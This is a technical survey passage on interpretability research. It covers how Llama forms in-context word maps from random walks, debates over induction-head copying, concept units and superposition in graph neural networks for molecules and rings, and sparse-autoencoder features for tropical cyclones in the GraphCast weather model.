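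The researchers also supply the roles. A successful scheme may contain distinctions that the network doesn't make, because an equation that uses positions from both ends can reproduce the representations of a network that encodes only positions from the left. So DISCOVER can show that a set of roles is sufficient without showing that the network uses those roles. An earlier version of the method learned the roles from the data, but McCoy and colleagues chose not to use it here so they could study how networks represent structure without also having to discover which structure to look for.

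A good fit also doesn't mean that a network multiplies fillers by roles. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather rather than explaining how feathers grow. Dai and colleagues took a small step towards an explanation by finding a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, whose removal sharply reduced accuracy on the comparison questions. They did not trace how the model assigns the numbers, or what happens when Mexico is only the place where a boot was made in one sentence and becomes the subject of the next.

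## A grid of words learned from the prompt

A prompt can give familiar words new relations to one another. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk across the grid, moving at each step to a word directly beside, above or below the current one, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the words in the order of the walk. Unlike a graph neural network, Llama receives no edges as input, and the prompt never mentions a grid. Yet once the prompt contains enough of the walk, the model's activation vectors for the 16 words form the grid.

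### From a walk to a map

"Apple" appears many times in a long walk, with a slightly different vector each time. Park and colleagues therefore took the activation vectors of the 50 most recent words at one layer and averaged those belonging to the same word. They slid this window along the prompt to see how the averages changed. A window of 50 words may not include all 16 words in the grid, so they ran 16 walks, each starting from a different word.

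Plotted on their first two principal components, the 16 averages form a recognisable grid in layer 26 of 32. The grid is wider in the middle, which the researchers attribute to walks visiting the central words more often. They repeated the experiment with words arranged in a ring, using a prompt that listed random pairs of neighbours. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other in layer 26, as they were on the ring.

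Flat pictures of high-dimensional data can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the graph and 0 otherwise. The sum includes both (i, j) and (j, i), so every edge counts twice. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors.

The vectors for a ring of four words (apple, bird, sand, math and back to apple) can be placed at the corners of a unit square.

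| Arrangement | apple | bird | sand | math | Squared edge lengths | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring order | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 |
| Scrambled | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 12 |

A model could also lower the energy without learning anything about the ring. Halving all the distances cuts the energy to a quarter, and giving every word the same vector cuts it to zero. Dividing the energy by the sum of squared distances between all pairs of words removes the effect of scale. That sum is 16 for both arrangements, so the results are 0.5 and 0.75. In Llama, the energy fell as the prompt grew but never reached zero, and standardised vectors gave similar but noisier results.

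The energy also helps explain the pictures. Park and colleagues proved that if the vectors minimise the energy without collapsing, their first two principal components are the two smoothest non-constant patterns on the graph. On a ring, these patterns are waves that complete one cycle, the same waves that put the months on a circle. Llama's components matched the predicted patterns with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 for the grid and the ring, and about 0.75 for a hexagonal grid.

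### A sudden improvement

Park and colleagues measured how well the model follows the graph by adding up the probabilities it gave to all valid next words. As the prompt got longer, this accuracy rose slowly at first, then much faster beyond a certain length. Larger grids needed longer prompts. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the fast rise. The researchers took this as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

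A model could also succeed by remembering which words had followed the current one. Park and colleagues compared Llama with an idealised copier that is always right once it has seen the relevant word and always wrong before that. With n words and a prompt of l tokens, its expected accuracy is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

With 50 words and 50 tokens, a copier that needs to see the word once would reach 64% accuracy, and one that needs to see it twice would reach 26%. Neither copier's curve fitted Llama's two-phase rise on a ring of 50 words or a grid of 25. But this mismatch rules out only two very simple kinds of copying, and real copying in a transformer need not become perfect after one or two examples. On hexagonal grids, Llama generally did worse than both copiers.

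### Map or by-product

Park and colleagues also moved a word on the map by changing the last word's vector along the first two principal components until it had another word's coordinates. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random change. Including the third component raised the figure to 68%. The map's directions evidently affect the prediction, though the researchers call the test preliminary. The test also doesn't separate the effect of a word's position from that of its identity. A vector with the coordinates of "sand" might make later layers treat the word as "sand" and copy whatever followed "sand" in the prompt.

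*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, ICLR Blogposts) argues that the model copies its answers from earlier in the prompt. An induction circuit consists of two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about each word to the vector of the word after it. When "apple" appears again, induction heads attend to the words that came after earlier occurrences of "apple" and make those words more likely as the next word. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours on the grid, so every word copied this way is a valid answer.

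Arditi ranked Llama's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they act as induction heads and as previous-token heads, then switched off the top 32 of one kind at a time. Accuracy after a thousand tokens, normally about 90%, fell to about 40% without the induction heads and 30% without the previous-token heads. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The grid broke up without the previous-token heads but stayed intact without the induction heads, so an intact grid is not enough for good predictions.

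Arditi's explanation for the grid is that previous-token heads blend each word with its neighbours. The simplest version adds to each word's vector the average of its neighbours' vectors. Suppose that the four words on the small ring start with vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, so that every pair has a squared distance of 2. After one round of blending,

apple′ = apple + ½(bird + math)

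bird′ = bird + ½(apple + sand)

The difference is ½(apple − bird − sand + math), which has a squared length of 1. For the opposite words, apple′ − sand′ is still apple − sand, with a squared length of 2. These are the squared lengths of the sides and diagonals of a unit square, so one round of blending turns four unrelated vectors into the ring with an energy of 8. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors on the four-by-four grid, and the grid appeared in the plot. In Llama, when "math" came just after "plane", its vectors tended to lie between the averages for the two words, as expected from blending.

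Blending doesn't explain why the grid appears late, as Arditi acknowledges, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a possible reason in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. In their model of a transformer, each word's vectors settle towards a fixed value as the prompt grows. After k tokens, the gap is at most a constant divided by √k, so halving this limit takes four times as much text. Attention in each layer then averages over neighbours again, which removes patterns that alternate from one word to the next and preserves gradual ones. On the ring of four, one round of blending turns the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) into zeros and leaves (1, 0, −1, 0) unchanged. The proof assumes that attention selects words according to the graph and doesn't explain how it comes to do so. In real models, this assumption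 accounted for more than 70% of the attention connections.

### Evidence for more than copying

A model that only copies word pairs from its prompt should fail on pairs that never appeared there. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* with a hidden grid of 16 places, each standing for four words from one category, such as animals or food. For each place the walk visited, the prompt showed only one of its words, chosen at random. The researchers left certain pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the prompt, then tested Gemma-2-27B on them. The model still scored words from neighbouring places above the rest, though less clearly than for pairs it had seen.

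The model therefore wasn't just repeating exact pairs. But it could have got the same result by copying more loosely, from one animal to another, because the four words at each place had related meanings. In a second test, which used a grid of 36 unrelated words, showing the test sequence once near the start of the prompt barely changed the scores. A model that relied on copying that sequence should have done better. Hosseini and colleagues also found that the activation vectors for successive words followed a straighter path as the prompt grew, but they didn't intervene to test whether this helps prediction.

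In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring of the same 16 words. With equal amounts of each, both shapes appeared in the model's representations, in perpendicular sets of directions. They argue that copying alone would have produced a single blended map. However, they don't report what Arditi's blending model would produce from the same prompts. Their normalised energy, which should fall as a map forms, also rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 in long ones.

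They then intervened on 200 pairs of prompts that ended with the same word, one from a grid walk and one from a ring walk. They copied the last word's activation vector from one prompt into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved from the neighbours on one graph to those on the other, with 1 meaning a complete switch. The score was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30. The last score is less impressive because a vector taken so near the end of the network already contains most of the answer. After the transplant at layer 30, the model even favoured neighbours whose link to the last word had never appeared in the receiving prompt. But the prompt that supplied the vector was 1,400 tokens long and a four-by-four grid has only 24 edges, so those links had almost certainly appeared in that prompt, and the vector could have contained answers copied from it.

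The steering experiment is harder to explain by copying. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average vector for ring prompts from the average for grid prompts, then added five times the difference to the last word's vector in new ring prompts. This moved the model's preference 0.449 of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it by 0.019, and a vector computed from shuffled labels by −0.006. One vector averaged over many prompts can hardly store what followed each word, so it probably acts more like a signal of which graph applies. Links missing from the ring prompt were still hard to strengthen this way, which suggests that the model also relies on the word pairs in the prompt.

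Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model infers structure and copies in parallel. Arditi's results are compatible with this, since accuracy was still about 40% without the top 32 induction heads, compared with about 20% for guessing among the 16 words. But weaker induction heads could explain some of the difference.

### Using the map for another task

A model can continue a walk by copying, so a test of whether it uses the map should require more than that. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairs in which the second word was two places below the first, and then asked models to apply the rule to a new word. Four open-weight models formed the map but answered correctly only about 40% of the time on the four-by-four grid. For rules with a single step, guessing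 any neighbour seen in the walk would have scored about 30%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some of the models scored above 75%, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle.

Models also continued a walk reliably when it was the start of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their answer. The maps were equally good in both cases. The copying account roughly predicts this difference, because induction heads look up the current token, which in the second case is a formatting marker instead of the last word of the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations "largely inert". They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

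The prompt was part of the problem. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues put up to 32 worked examples before the question. Each example had its own walk, placement of words on the graph and solved pairs. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families, even when the examples came from graphs of a different shape.

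With worked examples in the prompt, the model relied more on its map, though the map itself was no better. A linear probe could distinguish neighbours from other words about equally well with and without the examples. Matsutani and colleagues measured the reliance by removing the map's directions from the vectors and comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. The difference was larger when the prompt contained worked examples. The words in the rule's solved pairs also lined up better with the map. The researchers describe the model's use of the map as partial, and attribute some of the improvement to shortcuts, such as ruling out possible answers.

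### Maps that move

The new map doesn't always replace an old one. Language models normally arrange the days of the week in a ring, as they do the months. Park and colleagues shuffled the days, placed them on a new ring and gave Llama pairs of neighbours from it. The first two principal components still showed the usual week, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, so a plot of only the first two would have missed it. Even so, with enough examples, the model's predictions switched to the new order.

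David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, got a different result by stating the new order outright instead of giving examples of it. In a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the distances between the days' vectors had a correlation of 0.87 with distances around the new ring and −0.03 with distances around the usual one. Describing the seven days as members of a family tree could also arrange their vectors by depth in the tree. But these vectors came from the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. At the token for the day itself, the vectors still followed the usual week, so the model represented both orders at different positions in the same prompt. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters kept the usual ring even at the last token.

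One test of how the larger model used the new order replaced the vector of the day in a question with another day's vector. The model then named the day after the substitute every time, following the stated order in one kind of prompt and the usual order in the other. Guessing would succeed 14% of the time. The model evidently combined which day it was given with the order that applied, but looking the day up in the stated list would give the same result, so the test doesn't show that the model used the ring. When asked for the day one to six steps ahead, the model was right 57% of the time if it had to answer at once and every time if it wrote out the steps.

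A map can also move when its shape and the question stay the same. Matsutani and colleagues found that probes trained on prompts with worked examples failed on prompts without them, even for the same walk. Adding the examples shifted all the words' vectors together, almost at right angles to the map. The shift alone wouldn't affect these probes, which measure distances between words, but the directions that held the map had also changed.

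Suppose a layer has four units, and the words apple, bird, sand and math form a square in the first two units in one prompt and in the last two in another. The energy is 8 in both prompts. A probe of the first two units would show the square in the first prompt but all four words at the same point in the second.

A direction that tracks a concept in one context may therefore fail in another, even within a single prompt. If a probe's score drops partway through a conversation, the information may be gone, or it may now lie along a different direction. Dirichlet energy can help distinguish these cases because it depends only on distances, which don't change when the map rotates. However, researchers can calculate it only if they already know the graph.

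## Chemical groups and rings in small graph neural networks

Llama had to infer the grid of words from a walk across it, whereas a graph neural network (GNN) receives the graph's edges as input. The edges don't label larger structures such as rings or nitro groups, so if a network uses these concepts, it must have learned to represent them in its node states during training. Molecules are convenient for studying this because atoms and bonds form a graph and chemists have already named many of the important groups.

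### One round of message passing

Grohe (2020), in *word2vec, node2vec, graph2vec, X2vec*, gives a simple version of the message-passing rule. With a constant vector b added, it is

hᵥ′ = ReLU(U hᵥ + W Σ hᵤ + b)

where hᵥ is the state of node v and the sum runs over its neighbours u. Training sets the matrices U and W and the vector b. Every node uses the same ones, so the network can process graphs of any size. The sum also comes out the same in whatever order the neighbours are listed, which matters because the nodes of a graph have no natural order.

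A nitro group is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms. Together with the carbon atom it is attached to, it makes a graph with four nodes. Let each starting state mark the element as (carbon, nitrogen, oxygen). Suppose that one unit of the first layer, with invented weights, computes

ReLU(3 × nitrogen + number of oxygen neighbours − 4)

where "nitrogen" is 1 for a nitrogen atom and 0 otherwise.

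| Atom | Starting state | Sum over neighbours | New unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Nitrogen | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | 1 |
| Each oxygen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

The unit is active only at the nitrogen atom. It would stay at zero for a nitrogen with one oxygen neighbour, or for a phosphorus atom with four. In the next layer, the carbon and the two oxygens receive the unit's value of 1 from the nitrogen, so a second unit could mark all four atoms.

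To classify a whole molecule, the network has to combine its node states into one vector, a step called pooling. It can take the sum, the mean or the maximum of each unit over all the nodes. For the unit in the table, these are 1, 0.25 and 1. In a molecule with two nitro groups, the sum would be 2 while the maximum would still be 1, so only the sum gives the number of groups. Output weights then turn the pooled vector into a score for each class.

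### One ring or two triangles

An atom's neighbours are enough to identify a nitro group, but identifying a ring requires knowing whether a path of bonds leads back to the atom where it began. If all nodes start in the same state, the network cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, whatever its weights. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so the first layer applies the same weights to the same numbers and gives every node the same new state. Each later layer also starts from identical states and produces identical states. After any number of layers, pooling therefore combines the same six identical vectors for both graphs.

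This limit matches that of a much older procedure, the Weisfeiler-Leman test, which began as a way of fingerprinting molecules. The simplest version starts by giving all nodes the same colour. It then gives two nodes of the same colour different colours if they have different numbers of neighbours of some colour, and repeats this until nothing changes. If two graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of some colour, they can't be the same graph. Grohe explains that a GNN with identical starting states can't distinguish any graphs that the test can't. One design, the graph isomorphism network (GIN), is as powerful as the test, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026). More powerful networks compute states for pairs or larger groups of nodes, but the computation this requires has kept them from wide use.

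The test distinguishes almost all graphs, so how much the limit matters in practice depends on the data. *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (2022) points out that the test cannot distinguish between graphs of equal size in which every node has the same number of neighbours. The limit also assumes that no node has identifying features, an assumption that ordinary GNNs can easily avoid, according to *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024). Atoms differ in element and number of bonds, which often gives a network indirect evidence of a ring.

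*Random Probing for Structural Self-Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Peltonen, Bilgi and Atasu, 2026) traces the problem to closed walks, which follow edges and end at the node where they began. From any node in either graph, there are eight walks of three steps. In a triangle, two of the eight are closed, one in each direction, while in the ring of six none are. Message passing sums what arrives along all eight walks and can't isolate the part that started at the node itself.

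Their solution is to give each node a random number z, either +1 or −1, and to add up neighbours' numbers for three rounds. If the nodes of a triangle are u, v and w, then v ends up with 2zᵥ + 3zᵤ + 3z_w. Multiplying this by v's own number gives

2 + 3zᵥzᵤ + 3zᵥz_w

because zᵥ² is always 1. The two products average to zero over many random draws, which leaves 2, the number of closed walks. The same calculation on the ring of six leaves 0. A single draw is too noisy, since it can give −4, 2 or 8, so the method averages over several. In tests of counting cycles, a network with such a layer did better than other methods that use random numbers.

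### Nitro units in a mutagenicity model

Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues examined individual units in GNNs in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (2022, formally published in 2023). To their knowledge, it was the first study of its kind. Their main example is a network that predicts whether a molecule is mutagenic, meaning that it can cause genetic mutations. The network has three GIN layers with 64 units each, followed by sum pooling and one set of output weights.

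They adapted the overlap test that Bau and colleagues had used to find airplane units in an image network. The possible concepts were logical formulas built from simple properties, such as "is nitrogen", "is next to two oxygens" and "has three neighbours". There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search. For each unit, the search keeps the ten best formulas, extends each by using "and" or "or" to add another property or its negation, and repeats with the ten best results.

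A formula's score is the product of two numbers. The first is the same overlap score as for images, calculated over nodes instead of image areas. The second is the share of the unit's total activity that falls on nodes where the formula is true. Suppose a unit has the values 1 at the carbon, 3 at the nitrogen and 2 at each oxygen of the four-node graph, and the formula picks out the nitrogen and the oxygens. If any value above 0.5 counts as active, the overlap is 3/4, the share is 7/8 and the score is 0.66. With a threshold of 1.5, the overlap rises to 1 and the score to 0.88. The search picks the threshold with the highest average score across the molecules in the data.

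Unit 50 in the last layer detected nitro groups and unit 0 detected carbon rings. This makes chemical sense, since nitro groups and aromatic rings are known indicators of mutagenicity. Other units counted towards a prediction that the molecule was not mutagenic. Unit 22, for example, seemed to respond to every part of a molecule outside its carbon rings and nitro groups.

Only pooling and one set of weights separate these units from the output, so a unit's contribution to the prediction is exactly its pooled value times its weight. This is more direct evidence that the network uses a unit than a probe can provide. The evidence for the label "carbon ring" is weaker. Ring membership wasn't on the list of properties, so the label is the researchers' interpretation of the unit's formula and of the molecules that activate it. The molecules in this collection are aromatic compounds, which contain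 rings, so a unit that only responds to carbons bonded to other carbons could look like a ring detector.

At least three units acted roughly as nitro detectors, with slightly different formulas. Switching off a single unit was therefore a poor measure of its importance, because similar units remained. The researchers instead measured how differently each unit affected the scores of the two classes. The most important units had middling concept scores, around 0.5, so they were not the easiest to describe.

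A description can also match a unit's activity well without showing how the unit affects the network's prediction. In a network that sorts graphs from a film database by genre, descriptions based only on a node's number of neighbours had a perfect score of 1 for many units. One unit was active at nodes with at most seven neighbours and strongly favoured "action", while another was active at nodes with at most five and strongly favoured "romance".

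Training for longer made the units harder to describe. Xuanyuan and colleagues trained mutagenicity models for 1 to 400 passes through the data. The models trained for 100 and 400 passes were equally accurate on new molecules, but their concept scores differed considerably. On Reddit discussion threads, scores stayed fairly steady for the first 50 passes and then dropped sharply, with little gain in accuracy. In networks with ten layers, scores also fell from earlier to later layers.

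These scores measure only how well a unit fits formulas built from the researchers' list. Most of the properties on the list concern a node and its immediate neighbours, while the last layer of a three-layer network can combine information from nodes up to three steps away. A unit that learned a larger pattern would get a low score even if a chemist could easily name the pattern. The decline may therefore be partly due to the limits of the list.

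The search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find it and applies it to image networks. When concepts overlapped, as "is nitrogen" and "is next to oxygen" do in molecules, 10% to 40% of the formulas from earlier beam searches were not the best. Nobody has reported this figure for GNNs.

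*Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2025) applied the unit method to another collection of molecules, with less impressive results. One formula scored 0.889 for one class and 0.913 for the other. It covers every atom except nitrogens two steps from a phosphorus, so in most molecules it covers almost every atom. Lu and colleagues object that a list of such formulas doesn't show how the network combines its concepts into a decision.

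Their alternative, TreeX, doesn't assume that a single unit represents each concept. It groups similar node states into clusters, matches each cluster to a typical fragment of a molecule, and learns weighted rules that use these fragments to reproduce the network's output. Three of the fragments they describe contained nitro groups, and another contained an amine group, in which nitrogen is bonded to hydrogen. TreeX therefore recovered the network's concepts from whole node states, although the nitro group again appeared more than once.

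Networks do not always have a single unit that cleanly detects a chemical group. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searched for 14 groups in a language model for molecules, which receives no graph. For nitrates, a sparse autoencoder entry had a perfect F1 score of 1, while the best single unit scored only 0.056 (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms). Nitrates occurred in only 0.1% of the training molecules. In the mutagenicity model, nitro groups help to determine the answer. This difference in task may explain the contrast between the two models just as well as the difference in input does.

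### Artificial graphs with known concepts

With real molecules, it is hard to tell which concepts a network ought to have learned. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) therefore built artificial graphs in which the relevant concepts are unambiguous, and tested whether the networks gave each concept its own direction. They compared three designs. The graph convolutional network (GCN) sums neighbours' states using weights that depend on how many neighbours each node has. GIN adds the states and passes the result through a small MLP. The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

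In the Pairwise dataset, every graph is a chain of 20 nodes, and most nodes have one of 16 types. The network has to report each type that occurs on two adjacent nodes. Because all the graphs have the same shape, any overlap between concepts can't come from differences in shape.

In the Conjunction dataset, the concepts are rings of three, four, five and six nodes. A graph gets label A if it contains both a triangle and a hexagon, and label B if it contains both a square and a pentagon. Other graphs contain a pair such as a triangle and a square and get neither label, so one ring is never enough to decide. Each node's only input feature is its number of neighbours.

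This task is possible despite the ring-and-triangles limit. Each ring joins the rest of its graph at a single node, the anchor, so its other nodes form a row in which each has exactly two neighbours. The row has two nodes in a triangle and five in a hexagon. A network can identify the ring from the length of this row without establishing that the row closes into a loop.

The researchers measured features in two ways. For a property of nodes, such as being inside a triangle, they trained a linear probe on the last node states before pooling and took its weights as the feature's direction. For each class in Pairwise, they averaged the pooled vectors of all graphs with only that class to get a class centroid.

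To count how many dimensions the directions effectively use, they stacked them as the rows of a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the directions together extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. They calculated the effective rank with the formula that Bereska and colleagues applied to dictionary entries, exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is now the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The superposition index is the number of features divided by the effective rank. An index of 1 means that the features don't share dimensions. For rock, paper and scissors at the corners of a triangle, the two singular values are equal, so the effective rank is 2 and the index is 3/2.

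The index can stay low even when features overlap heavily. Four ring detectors in two perpendicular pairs, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 within each pair, have an effective rank of 3.2 and an index of only 1.24. Pertl and colleagues therefore added a measure based on the average squared cosine between features. It is 0 when features overlap as little as geometrically possible and 1 for random directions. The directions for rock, paper and scissors score 0 because three directions in a plane can't overlap less.

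### More width, more overlap

On Pairwise, overlap fell as the layer got wider, rose again when the number of units was close to the number of classes, 16, and then fell once more. The pattern appeared in all three designs. Pertl and colleagues suggest that extra units have two competing uses, spreading out existing features and forming new ones. Near 16 units, the network mostly forms new features, which crowds the space until no more are left to learn. In support of this, the peak in overlap usually came when the number of learned features stopped growing.

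In wide layers, the class centroids came close to the best possible arrangement, while the node features often overlapped as much as random directions or more. The researchers conclude that the later steps largely resolve the overlap in the node states. However, the comparison doesn't follow one set of concepts through pooling. The node probes detected a node's type or its neighbours' types, while the centroids represented types that occur side by side somewhere in the graph.

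Some networks were accurate despite using fewer dimensions than they had units, and sometimes fewer than the number of features. One cause was the ReLU, which removes a dimension if a unit's value is negative for every graph. Replacing the last ReLU with a leaky version, which only shrinks negative values, made this much less common.

### Four kinds of ring in sixteen units

For the rings, Pertl and colleagues used three-layer networks with 16 units per layer and trained each design 250 times. In many of the trained networks, at least two ring detectors were nearly collinear (cosine similarity above 0.9 or below −0.9), even though 16 units are more than enough for four perpendicular directions.

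| Network | Pooling | At least one nearly collinear pair, nodes | All pairs nearly collinear, nodes | At least one nearly collinear pair, after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | mean | 87.8% | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| GCN | max | 78.8% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| GIN | mean | 44.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| GIN | max | 41.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| GAT | mean | 64.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GAT | max | 63.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |

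Two random directions in 16 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.25 in absolute value, so chance can't explain these figures. Many highly accurate networks had this overlap, so it wasn't a sign of failure. In the networks where all four detectors were nearly collinear, the shared direction seems to represent rings in general.

The figures can include weak probes, because a probe counted as having found a feature if its AUC was at least 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. A weak "square" probe may mostly detect rings of any size, which would make it resemble a weak "triangle" probe even if the network held better information elsewhere. The figures also include pairs that point in opposite directions, although such a pair can keep two concepts apart at the two ends of one axis. The study didn't change any node states, so it doesn't show that the networks use these directions.

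### Why neighbouring sizes share a direction

The overlapping pairs were most often triangles with squares and pentagons with hexagons. Part of the reason is how little a shallow network has to work with. If we ignore the nonlinear steps, the node states after three layers are

H ≈ X Θ₀ + Ã X Θ₁ + Ã² X Θ₂ + Ã³ X Θ₃

where X lists each node's starting value, the matrix Ã carries values one step along the edges, and each Θ contains learned weights. Since X has just one number per node, every unit is a mixture of the same four quantities, gathered over walks of zero to three steps. Adding more units only adds more mixtures. The nonlinear steps can create further quantities, but all four ring detectors have to start from these.

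Pertl and colleagues attribute the pairing to detectors for neighbouring ring sizes reusing many of the same short closed walks. But Peltonen and colleagues explain that message passing can't separate closed walks from other walks, so the networks have only totals that include both.

For pentagons and hexagons, the construction of the graphs suggests a more specific reason. Three layers carry information three steps. In either ring, a three-step walk around the ring from the anchor passes only nodes with two neighbours. The two nodes next to the anchor also have the same three-step surroundings in both rings. If the rest of the graph matches, three of a pentagon's five nodes therefore get the same states as their counterparts in a hexagon, whatever the weights, and no probe can separate them, however many units the layer has. Only the two nodes furthest from the anchor can be used to identify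 the ring as a pentagon.

This doesn't explain the overlap between triangles and squares, because three layers are enough to distinguish them at every node. The general similarity of their short walks explains that overlap better.

After pooling, the directions reflected the task more than the size of the rings. In GIN with mean pooling, the direction for triangles aligned with the direction for hexagons, and both rings were needed for label A. Pertl and colleagues suggest that the networks can classify graphs correctly from small remaining differences between units, or from the strength of activity along a shared direction.

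### How pooling affects the units

Max pooling takes the maximum of each unit separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of mean pooling. Suppose a graph has two nodes with the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), each representing one concept. Their maximum is (1, 1), which preserves both concepts. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the states to (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The maximum is now (0.71, 0.71), the same as for the second node alone, so the first concept is lost. Max pooling therefore favors placing concepts on separate units.

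The Pairwise results fit this reasoning. As Pertl and colleagues gradually moved the pooling step from the mean towards the maximum, the features generally lined up better with single units. The results for rings are less clear. Max pooling reduced the share of GCN networks with a nearly collinear pair of node features by 9 percentage points, but the reductions of 3 points for GIN and 1 point for GAT are small enough to be due to chance. Among the pooled features, such pairs became more common in GIN and GAT.

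A graph input therefore specifies which items are related, but it doesn't give each concept its own unit. After training, several units in the mutagenicity model represented the nitro group, and two kinds of ring in the artificial task often shared one direction. Researchers can, however, build a separate value for each concept into the network. *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (2026) adds a layer that must predict a score for each of a chosen set of concepts, and makes the final prediction depend only on those scores.

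## Tropical cyclones in a graph-network weather model

Weather, like chemistry, is one of the few subjects with clear answers against which to check a network's concepts. Chemists can say whether an atom belongs to a nitro group, and meteorologists record the position and strength of every tropical cyclone at six-hour intervals. Researchers have used these records to look for representations of cyclones inside GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast is a far larger GNN than the ones that detect rings.

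Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) describe GraphCast, a model with 36.7 million parameters. It uses the current weather and the weather six hours ago to predict the weather six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to ten days. In their tests, GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 targets.

An encoder transfers the weather from about a million grid points to a mesh of 40,962 nodes covering the globe. Sixteen layers of message passing then update a state of 512 numbers at each node, and a decoder turns the final states back into weather. To build the mesh, Lam and colleagues started with an icosahedron, which has 12 corners, and split every triangle into four, six times over. They kept the edges from every stage, so the original nodes have edges that span thousands of kilometres as well as short ones, while the nodes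 added last have only short ones.

This graph is the same for every forecast, so it doesn't contain cyclones the way a molecule's graph contains rings. A cyclone moves across the mesh nodes, so the network has to represent it in the nodes' states.

### An entry for cyclones

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, ran GraphCast on four decades of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. They collected 2.39 billion node states after layer 8, halfway through the model, and trained SAEs on them. Their main SAE has 4,096 dictionary entries and keeps only the 32 largest strengths at each node.

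To find cyclones, they used weather maps from 2019 to 2021 on which people had marked them. For each entry, they trained a probe to predict from that entry's strength alone whether a node lay inside a cyclone. Only about one node in 10,000 does, so a probe that never reported a cyclone would be right 99.99% of the time. They therefore used the F1 score instead of accuracy. If A is the set of nodes that the probe marks and M is the set of nodes inside a cyclone, then

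F1 = 2|A ∩ M| / (|A| + |M|)

where the vertical bars count the nodes in a set. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the sets don't overlap. If a cyclone covers 10 nodes and the probe marks 12, including 8 of those 10, the score is 16/22, or 0.73.

The best SAE entry scored 0.48. It was active in all the major ocean basins where cyclones occur, and it tracked individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021. The best single unit scored 0.01, which MacMillan and Ouellette call essentially random. That seems too harsh, because marking half the nodes at random would score about 0.0002. Even a unit that detected 90% of the cyclone nodes, with false alarms at only 1% of the others, would score 0.018. The low score shows that no single unit identifies cyclones cleanly, but a unit could still carry a good deal of information about them. The comparison also omits probes that use all 512 units,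 which in language models generally did at least as well as SAE entries.

Results differed for other weather events. For atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to coasts such as California's, a single unit scored 0.30, and one of the SAEs scored no higher. For blocking, in which a persistent area of high pressure obstructs the usual westerly flow, no entry in any of the SAEs scored above 0.1. Cyclone scores were highest with dictionaries of 2,048 or 4,096 entries, perhaps because larger ones split cyclones into several kinds, such as Atlantic hurricanes and Pacific typhoons.

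Cyclone entries also occur in models other than GNNs. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, found one in SONNY, a small weather transformer. The entry's activity peaked on a day in September 2018 when Typhoon Mangkhut was at Category 5, the highest category.

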